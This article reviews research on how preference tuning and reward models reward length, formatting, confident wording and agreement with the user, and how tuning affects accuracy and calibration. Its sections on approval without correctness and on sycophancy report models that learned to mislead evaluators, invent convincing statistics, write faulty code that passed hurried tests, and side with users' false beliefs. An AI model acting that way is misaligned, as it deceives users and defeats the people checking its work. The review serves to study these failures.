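Newer reward models don't all favor length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words), then wrote a longer version of the correct solution (477 words).

The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The wrong solution is the same in both columns.

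| Reward model | Correct solution at normal length | Correct solution made wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length. It appeared to do well in the second column because the correct solutions there were also longer. The same bias toward length would presumably make it score a long wrong solution above a short correct one, but the experiment didn't test this.

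Padding the correct solution made the four newer models choose the wrong one more often, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. Some of the penalty may be justified if the padding made the reasoning harder to follow or introduced mistakes.

The penalty may also be specific to this kind of task. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, all five models tended to score longer answers higher. The rank correlations between length and score were 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations are across answers to different prompts, so the longer answers may have deserved their higher scores.

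The reward models still favored confident wording. They chose a correct answer over a plainly stated wrong one an average of 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They also favored agreement with the user. On questions they had judged correctly without a hint, they preferred a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when the user suggested it.

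LLM judges also differ from one another. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five on 50 pairs in which one answer was nearly three times as long as the other but added no new facts. The length scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The formatting scores are calculated the same way for pairs with identical content, where one answer has headings, bold text or lists and the other is in plain prose.

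| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges favored longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward shorter ones. Claude's score amounts to a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. One of the paper's summary claims is that all the judges preferred concise answers, but its detailed results contradict this.

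When Soumik cut complete answers down to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. So they could recognize useful length, but three of them also rewarded padding. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and they differ so much that their results are a poor guide to any newer judge.

### Is style part of quality?

One reply to these studies is that readers are right to care about presentation. *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook, argues that style is intertwined with information. A book that retells familiar material well can become a bestseller, and a chat model that is more enjoyable to use gives people something of value. A better style also doesn't have to be longer. Lambert attributes the high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 chat models partly to their being more succinct and clever than others of the time.

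He compares how two versions of Tülu 3 70B explain what RLHF is. The instruction-tuned version answers in four paragraphs of prose. The version after DPO gives similar information at greater length, with numbered points and headings for applications and challenges. A student might well find the second version easier to study from, but scoring the answers against an answer key would not count that benefit.

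Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. They trained reward models on human comparisons of answers to questions like these. The ordinary reward model predicted people's choices 62.2% of the time. Two methods that suppressed the influence of length on every question lowered this to 59.1% and 57.9%. A third method, which learned from the prompt how much length should count, reached 63.2%.

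The gain over the ordinary model is only one point, but the losses from the uniform methods suggest that people's preference for length depends partly on the question. Style control, the adjustment for length and formatting on some comparison sites, raises the same concern if it treats every question alike. Bu and colleagues measured agreement with people's choices but did not check whether the chosen answers were true.

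These arguments explain some of the results well. A correct 100-word answer can hold more useful information than a 50-word one, so it is reasonable to prefer it. For the same reason, it is reasonable that GPT-4 chose longer creative answers and that answers scored low when Feuer and colleagues had compressed them as far as possible.

They explain the judges' preference for formatting less well. Two people who looked at 30 of Soumik's pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to be conclusive, but if they are typical, those judges favor formatting far more than readers do. Usefulness also can't easily justify a preference for padding that adds no facts.

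The value of style does not justify preferring a wrong answer. Someone who wants advice about stress is worse off with 100 words that recommend ten cups of coffee than with 50 accurate ones. Confident wording also makes the reader less likely to notice the mistake. Lambert himself writes that longer answers can seem more trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, as paid raters often do.

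## Training experiments: longer and better-liked answers that are no more correct

Raters' preference for long or confident answers affects a chat model only if the model learns it in training. To test this, researchers compare the same model's answers before and after preference tuning. The two versions differ only in the tuning, so it must have caused any consistent difference between their answers.

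### RLHF and length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran this comparison on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using three public datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with prompts designed to make one better than the other, and no person compared them.

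| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model after RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues estimated how much of the gain in reward came from length by grouping answers into 20-token length ranges and comparing those from before and after RLHF within each group. With WebGPT, the reward model's average score rose by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. That estimate is uncertain because few of the tuned model's answers were as short as the original ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% of the gain was not due to length. The share not due to length was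 highest for Stack, perhaps because the starting model's answers were already near the length limit.

The researchers then removed the reward model altogether and scored each answer with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

An answer gets the maximum score of 1 if it is exactly the target length, regardless of its content. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of LLM judges compared the resulting models with the instruction-tuned model, and the models trained on length won about as often as those trained with a real reward model.

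To test whether the judges simply liked longer answers, Singhal and colleagues had the instruction-tuned model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those of the length-trained models but won only 48% and 52% of the time, so training on length must have changed the content as well. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive text, leaving fuller description as a way to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the length-trained models won 53% and 51% of comparisons on the same two datasets.

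Singhal and colleagues traced most of the bias to the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. When they balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers had no advantage, a new reward model predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5%. This suggests that the earlier model had learned little besides length.

These experiments are good evidence that RLHF lengthened answers and that length explained much of the apparent improvement. They don't show whether the longer answers were more correct, because nobody checked them against an answer key.

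### DPO and length

DPO can lengthen answers as much as RLHF does. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues used DPO to tune a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two public sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the winning answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the losing ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit post summaries, they averaged 37.9 and 35.2. The winning answers were only 5% and 8% longer, yet the tuned model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Answers also grew longer as β fell, as the theory predicts.

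Park and colleagues then added a length penalty, or regularizer, to the objective. It subtracts α × length from each answer's reward, where α sets the strength of the penalty. The steps that lead to ordinary DPO then give the score one extra term:

r = β × log(tuned probability / starting probability) + α × length + a term for the prompt

The winner's lead therefore changes by α times the difference in length. If α is 0.01 and one answer is 100 tokens longer, the length term alone gives that answer a lead of 1. The formula then gives a 73% chance that raters will choose it, before the model has learned anything. Because that result is already likely, the model changes little if the longer answer wins and much more if the shorter one does.

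With the regularizer, answers stayed close in length to the instruction-tuned model's. When GPT-4 compared them with the preferred answers in the data, they did about as well as the much longer answers from ordinary DPO. Since GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, the extra text probably added little of value.

Ordinary DPO can also produce shorter answers if the KL penalty (β) is strong enough, but this limits everything else the model might learn. When Park and colleagues compared models with the same average length, those with a weak KL penalty and the regularizer had win rates close to 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries than those with a strong KL penalty alone. Like Singhal and colleagues, they measured preference but not accuracy.

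### Length in newer models

Both studies used small models that are now old, and *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) notes that the evidence on length comes entirely from RLHF for chat. Newer models still show the effect. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), Li, Lou and colleagues ran RLHF on two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off, so the token counts below cover only the visible answer. They used prompts from the comparison site Arena and a recent reward model from the company Skywork.

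In a second version of the training, Li and colleagues multiplied each answer's reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer relative to other answers to the same prompt. LLM judges scored the models on two chat benchmarks.

| Model | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before RLHF | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| After RLHF | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
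| After RLHF with length control | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before RLHF | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| After RLHF | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| After RLHF with length control | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Ordinary RLHF roughly doubled the length of answers on Arena-Hard. But the larger model's score rose just as much when its answers stayed at their original length, so its gain did not depend on length. In the 2023 result, by contrast, a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement. Training with the newer reward model seems to have improved something else that judges like in Qwen3's answers, with the extra length as a side effect. Again, the scores measure judges' preferences, so they do not show whether the answers became more accurate.

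Skywork's reward models marked down padded mathematics solutions in the tests by Fein and colleagues, but they can evidently still encourage length in chat.

Some of the growth in length may come from the training algorithm rather than the ratings. Li and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code generation, reports that GRPO is biased toward longer responses, especially wrong ones, even when the rewards are verifiable. The original version of GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer among all the answer's tokens, so each token in a long answer gets a smaller penalty.

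Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using verifiable rewards. On one test, its responses, including the working, grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. With length control, they shrank to 1,764 tokens and accuracy rose to 94.0%. But on harder competition problems, ordinary GRPO shortened the responses. Longer answers after reinforcement learning are therefore not proof that raters prefer them. To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of raters' preferences, researchers would need to run the same algorithm with a reward that doesn't favor length.

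### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared human approval with correctness on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

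The researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Arena. They lacked enough human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate hurried evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a trial.

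People then judged answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had produced them. The 35 evaluators of the reading task were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

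| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval after RLHF | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The approval rates for wrong answers cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed cannot explain the increase. Evaluators did not try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs than on the original's.

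The tuned reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but was laid out clearly enough for evaluators to find the error easily.

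### The dispute over the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later reported serious flaws in the setup. The code for the reading task cut each story to 482 tokens during training. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, it answered no in 86–88% of cases. The reward models didn't receive the story, so their scores could reflect how convincing an argument sounded but not whether the story supported it.

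Under these conditions the model could hardly have learned to answer correctly. Its accuracy stayed close to 50% throughout, the same as guessing between two answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with a reward based on Arena votes, but gave both the model and the reward model the full story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Most of this gain came from access to the full story, since the model learned little beyond guessing when they kept the other changes but cut the stories again.

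The correction covers only one of the three cases. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would still approve more wrong answers from the corrected model. They also didn't retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues defend their choices in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that cutting off long text is common outside the richest laboratories, and that hiding the story imitates raters who don't have time to check it. The second argument is somewhat convincing, since a rater with three minutes to check a long source is in a similar position to that reward model. But the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented the setup as ordinary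 practice.

The experiment shows that training with a reward that can't detect factual errors can increase people's approval of wrong answers. It is weak evidence about RLHF in general, where the model and the raters may have the information they need. The programming result isn't direct evidence about human ratings either, because its reward came from two easy tests.

### Agreement with the user

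A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user. Sharma and colleagues (2023) did the best-known study of this in preference data. According to the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), they found that an answer matching the user's stated view often gets a higher rating, and that optimizing for those ratings can make a model less truthful. Shapira and colleagues later found consistent results in public reward models.

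Sharma and colleagues also tested whether sycophantic answers could mislead people, but Wen and colleagues point out that the prompt in this test told the model to deceive. The result shows what a model can do when instructed, but is weaker evidence of what it learns from ratings.

### Training models to be warm

Critics often say that ratings make models friendlier as well as wordier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied the effect of friendliness on its own in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer tone while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained five chat models on the warm replies: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

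This experiment used instruction tuning, with no raters choosing between answers, so it can show how a warm style affects accuracy but not whether human ratings produce that style.

The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four tests of factual questions. On average, their error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions (MedQA), 8.4 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia (TriviaQA). The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The rise of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's summary is larger than the average rise on any of these tests.

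The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. For example, a user might mention feeling sad, or ask for the capital of France and suggest that it is London. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each case.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 points |
| A feeling (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 points |
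| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and a feeling | 12.1 points |

These figures come from several separate statistical analyses, one of which gives a figure of 6.8 points for the extra errors on plain questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The effects of sadness and false beliefs are large enough to matter. A wrong but comforting answer could also do real harm to a user who is upset and mistaken.

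The warm answers were shorter than the originals, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. Longer answers contained slightly fewer errors, but the warm models' error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. A model can therefore become friendlier and less accurate without writing more. The warm models' scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model scored lower.

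Further training on these conversations might have lowered accuracy whatever the tone of the replies, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included this control for only two models. The comparison is less reliable for GPT-4o, which was added later, because its cold training used a lower learning rate, so each example changed the model less.

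The cold control is good evidence that the style of the replies affected accuracy. It can't show that warmth itself reduced accuracy, since the two sets of replies may differ in other ways. For instance, conciseness might help a model answer factual questions.

### Warmth or the training data?

A model trained on the unedited conversations would give a more natural baseline than a cold one. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, made that comparison with 15,870 conversations from the same source, about ten times as many. They used three models with about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Averaging their results over the three models gives these losses of accuracy on the tests that both studies used:

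| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 7.0 points | 5.7 points |
| TriviaQA | 7.0 points | 6.7 points |
| MedQA | 5.0 points | 5.3 points |

The models lost about as much accuracy without any change of tone. Shi and colleagues attribute this loss to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions. They then built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. After training on warm answers to these examples, the Llama model was as accurate as before on all three tests, while the DeepSeek model lost 2 points on MedQA and nothing on the other two.

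This appears to contradict the cold control, in which models also trained on casual conversations kept their accuracy. Shi and colleagues used smaller models and much more data, so the training may have done more general damage. They also used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues scored written answers. Neither study trained the same models on warm, cold and unedited replies, a comparison that would show whether a warm tone hurts accuracy, a cold tone helps it, or both.

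Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth itself can lower accuracy. When they instructed GPT-4o mini to be warm, without any training, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, a drop that training data can't explain. But the effect varies by model and task. The same instruction raised Llama's score on school mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the detailed prompt also encouraged it to work through the problem.

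Warm training on the smaller dataset also lowered the three models' scores on MASK, an honesty test that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, by 23, 9 and 13 points. A version that used warmth only for emotional support, and a direct, firm or professional tone elsewhere, lowered two of the scores by 8 and 6 points and raised the third by 20. The title's claim that empathy is not to blame is therefore too strong. The results fit the researchers' more careful statement that both the data and the tone mattered.

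They did not find the special effect of emotion that Ibrahim and colleagues had found. Emotional remarks lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 4 points for the original Llama model and 5 points for the version trained on warm answers. For DeepSeek, accuracy fell by 4 points for the original and 1 point for the warm version. However, the warm versions had been trained on the smaller dataset and had lost little accuracy to begin with.

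Shi and colleagues also ran a small experiment that more closely resembles preference tuning. They used reinforcement learning to train one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, mainly for empathy, with extra reward terms for length and response quality. The model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about its beliefs. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one run on one model, but it is the most direct link here between rewarding pleasing answers and a loss of accuracy.

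The content of warm training data also seems to matter. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four small models on warm replies and tested how often they gave in to harmful requests. Ordinary warm replies made two of the models give in more often. The researchers then rewrote the conversations so that the users were blunt and skeptical and the assistant calmed them down warmly. After training on these, all four models gave in less often than before, and their answers were still warmer than the originals. The study measured safety and did not test factual accuracy in the same way, but a similar approach might teach a model to correct a user kindly.

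### From small experiments to commercial models

Most of these experiments used public datasets and open models with no more than 8 billion parameters. Ibrahim and colleagues also tuned GPT-4o, but they used OpenAI's public tuning service to add a new tone to a finished product. A company that builds a chat model from the start collects its own comparisons, combines them with other kinds of training, and can track length and accuracy during training. It may notice and correct a bias that a research group leaves in place on purpose. It can also train for much longer, which could make an unnoticed bias worse.

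The source of the ratings may also matter. Chandna and colleagues accept that tuning on user feedback has led commercial systems to mislead people, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic. But the researchers doubt that this happens to a similar degree with paid annotators, who have less reason to reward flattery because it is directed at someone else.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 500 conversations. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then failed more often to give users support they deserved. The test cannot show which stage of training made the models sycophantic. But because a short instruction reduced the problem, the models must often have been able to give the more honest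 answer already.

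## Training experiments: do tuned models lose ability?

Researchers check whether a model loses ability during tuning by testing it before and after on tasks with known answers. Most compare the tuned model with the base model, so their results combine the effects of instruction tuning and preference tuning. A few compare it with the instruction-tuned model, which isolates the effect of preference tuning. The tests usually require short or multiple-choice answers, so they don't measure whether long chat answers are correct.

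### Where InstructGPT got worse

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 at each stage of turning it into InstructGPT. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest, 175-billion-parameter model. The prompts included a few worked examples (few-shot prompting). The last column gives scores for a version of RLHF that mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text.

| Task | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned | RLHF | RLHF with original text |
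|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Conversation about a passage (QuAC) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Counting and comparing facts in a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Judging whether a passage supports a statement (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

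Without the original text, the RLHF model scored well below GPT-3 on the first four tasks. Most of the loss on SQuADv2 appeared at the preference stage, while the HellaSwag score fell during instruction tuning. This split between stages is approximate because RLHF started from a more lightly tuned model than the one in the second column, trained on the example answers twice instead of 16 times.

Some of the loss may come from how the model words its answers. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". "Ages 25 to 44 came second" is also right, but would score only about 67% on the usual formula, which measures shared words. Worked examples show the model the expected format, and they raised the RLHF model's DROP score from 13.1 to 27.8. They helped much less on translation, raising the score from 24.2 to 26.6, compared with 39.9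 for GPT-3. Translation is therefore better evidence of a lost ability, although its scoring also depends on overlap with a reference translation.

To limit the loss of ability, the researchers kept training the model to predict text from GPT-3's original training data during RLHF. They did this by adding γ times the average log probability of that text to the usual RLHF objective. They set γ at 27.8 and used eight pieces of original text for every answer scored in RLHF, which doubled the training time. Labelers liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without the original text. With worked examples, it matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 but was still 2 points behind on DROP and 3 behind on translation.

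A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value on their smallest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The model still did worse than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP, and its reward dropped sharply. The penalty in this test measured the distance from GPT-3 itself, but only on answers to the tuning prompts, so the model could probably stay close to GPT-3 on those answers and still change on other kinds of text.

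These results suggest that RLHF had overwritten some skills. Training on the original text restored most of them, even though the reward model and its biases stayed the same.

The losses affected tasks that few of OpenAI's customers asked for. About 46% of the prompts in the reward model's data were requests for a piece of writing, and under 3% were questions about a supplied text. Most customers would have found the tuned model better, but a company that used GPT-3 to find answers in documents might have noticed the loss.

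### Gains in larger models

Soon afterwards, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported a different result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They ran RLHF on models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and averaged each model's accuracy across seven tests of knowledge, science, trivia and text completion.

Tuning made the small models worse. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained only the question, and scored about the same as before when it also included worked examples. Bai and colleagues call the gains "alignment bonuses".

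The comparison starts from base models, but it comes close to isolating the effect of preference tuning because the researchers skipped the usual instruction tuning. Before RLHF, they only trained each model to respond as if it had already read a prompt about a helpful assistant, which they describe as much like prompting.

The two larger models beat their base versions on every test except TriviaQA, which consists of factual questions without multiple-choice answers. The average score could therefore hide a loss of factual recall. In a separate experiment, RLHF on ordinary conversations improved the programming scores of models that Anthropic had already trained on code. Bai and colleagues presume that the models had become better at following instructions generally.

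The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement with InstructGPT. The seven tests did not include translation or the reading tasks on which GPT-3 lost the most ability. The companies also used different models, prompts and raters, so we can't tell from the two papers which difference mattered.

### GPT-4's exam scores and calibration

OpenAI made a similar comparison in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. This is good evidence against a broad loss of the kind of knowledge such exams test.

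However, the tuned model was less well calibrated. Calibration is the match between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right. For example, a model that gives each of 100 answers a probability of 80% is well calibrated if 80 are right and overconfident if only 60 are. On part of MMLU, a large test of academic and professional subjects, GPT-4's average gap between probability and accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points before tuning to 7.4 after.

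This may be because RLHF can turn labelers' slight preference into a much stronger one in the model, as in the earlier example. If tuning exaggerates the differences between the probabilities of exam answers in the same way, the model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. OpenAI's comparison doesn't establish the cause.

Poor calibration matters when someone relies on the model's probabilities. A company might have a person check every answer the model gives a probability below 70%. If tuning raises the probability of wrong answers above that threshold, more of them will reach customers, even if the model's exam average hasn't changed.

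### What an unchanged average can hide

A model's average score can also stay stable when training changes many of its answers from right to wrong and many others from wrong to right. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore counted both kinds of change, question by question, in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*.

They also corrected for guessing. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right both before and after tuning, but 15 right answers became wrong and 15 wrong answers became right. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, 30 wrong answers suggest that about 10 of its right answers were lucky guesses. About 3 of those 10 would become wrong by chance, so the formula counts 12 forgotten answers instead of 15.

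The researchers evaluated nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 tests. The table shows the overall results for base models and the chat versions that Alibaba and Meta released.

| Model | Right answers lost | Right answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
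| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 13.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 10.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The general-purpose models showed a slight net gain, and the coding models showed a net loss. Harmon and colleagues call this step instruction tuning, but both companies' chat models had also been through preference tuning, so the results reflect the combined effect of both.

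The changes varied by subject. The four general Qwen models gained 16% to 19% on multiple-choice mathematics and lost 4% to 8%. On the "culture" questions, Llama lost 25% and gained 4%. Those questions come from only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so they are weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

Random variation probably explains little of this. Intellect-2, a model that further training seems to have barely changed, lost 1.3% and gained 1.4% on the same measures.

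Differences in prompting are a more serious problem. The base models received worked examples, and on MMLU they had to answer immediately. The chat models received no examples but were told to think step by step. Some of the gains in mathematics may therefore come from the chance to work through the problem.

When Harmon and colleagues used the same chat prompt for every model in a test of base models with extra training on code or mathematics, the apparent forgetting was much larger. This did not make the comparison fairer, because the coding models often put the answer inside a program, where the scoring software couldn't find it. The researchers acknowledge that a model may still be able to produce a "forgotten" answer even if it no longer does so in response to that prompt.

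Harmon and colleagues also compared reasoning models trained on examples with those trained by reinforcement learning, and found no consistent difference in forgetting. The range of training data mattered more. Models trained only on mathematics or code usually forgot more than those trained on a broad mixture. In controlled experiments, however, Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than learning from examples. The released models that Harmon and colleagues compared differed in many other ways, which could have hidden such an effect.

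### The preference stage on its own

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured one model just before and just after DPO. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. Yuan first gave it instruction tuning on 862 examples of work with company filings, then used 549 preference pairs of two kinds:

- In 378 pairs, a detailed answer of about 200 words beat a version about half as long, with its numbers, dates and references removed.
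- In 171 pairs, a request to the right software tool beat a request to the wrong one.

Yuan used a version of DPO that averages the log probability over an answer's tokens, so that the model could not tell preferred answers from rejected ones by length alone. An extra term in the objective kept the probability of the preferred answers high. Yuan repeated the training eight times with different random seeds and tested on 160 questions per task.

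| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the company, section and date from a passage | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Write a request to a software tool in JSON, a structured data format | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

The sorting task required only a category label. After DPO, about 11% of the model's answers were invented labels and another 26% were valid labels for the wrong category, so most errors were wrong choices rather than faulty formatting. Final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77% across runs.

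Yuan suggests that sorting suffered most because its answers are bare labels, very unlike the long prose that won most of the comparisons. A lack of sorting examples in the preference pairs may not explain the drop by itself, since the pairs had no extraction examples either and extraction barely changed. Three tasks are too few to establish the cause.

The extraction task also shows how scoring can make a model appear to lose ability when it hasn't. Partway through training, the model began to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Its accuracy would have been 61.6% under exact matching, but was 98.8% when Yuan counted both forms as correct.

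GPT-4o mini wrote the detailed and shortened answers, so the experiment shows what preference tuning can do but not what tuning on human ratings usually does. The experiment also adjusted only 0.034% of the model's parameters. Yuan tested one answer per question and did not try to recover the sorting skill with other prompts, so the model may still have had it.

Other tests of DPO, including those by Kim and colleagues and Feuer and colleagues described earlier, found smaller average losses. Harmon and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2024), who found moderate forgetting from RLHF and reduced it by averaging the model's weights from before and after tuning. Yuan cites a 2026 study by Pollanen in which a Llama model got worse at logic tasks as DPO separated winning answers from losing ones more strongly (correlation −0.91).

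Alibaba's developers described a similar trade-off in their early Qwen models. Lambert quotes their note, which reported that DPO led to "improvements in human preference evaluation but degradation in benchmark evaluation". The note doesn't give the size of either change.

The Allen Institute for AI chose among several saved versions, or checkpoints, of its Olmo 3 model. According to Lambert, it passed over the checkpoints that LLM judges scored highest for chat and picked one that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning. The checkpoints with the highest chat scores were evidently not the most capable, though they may still have been more capable than the model before preference tuning.

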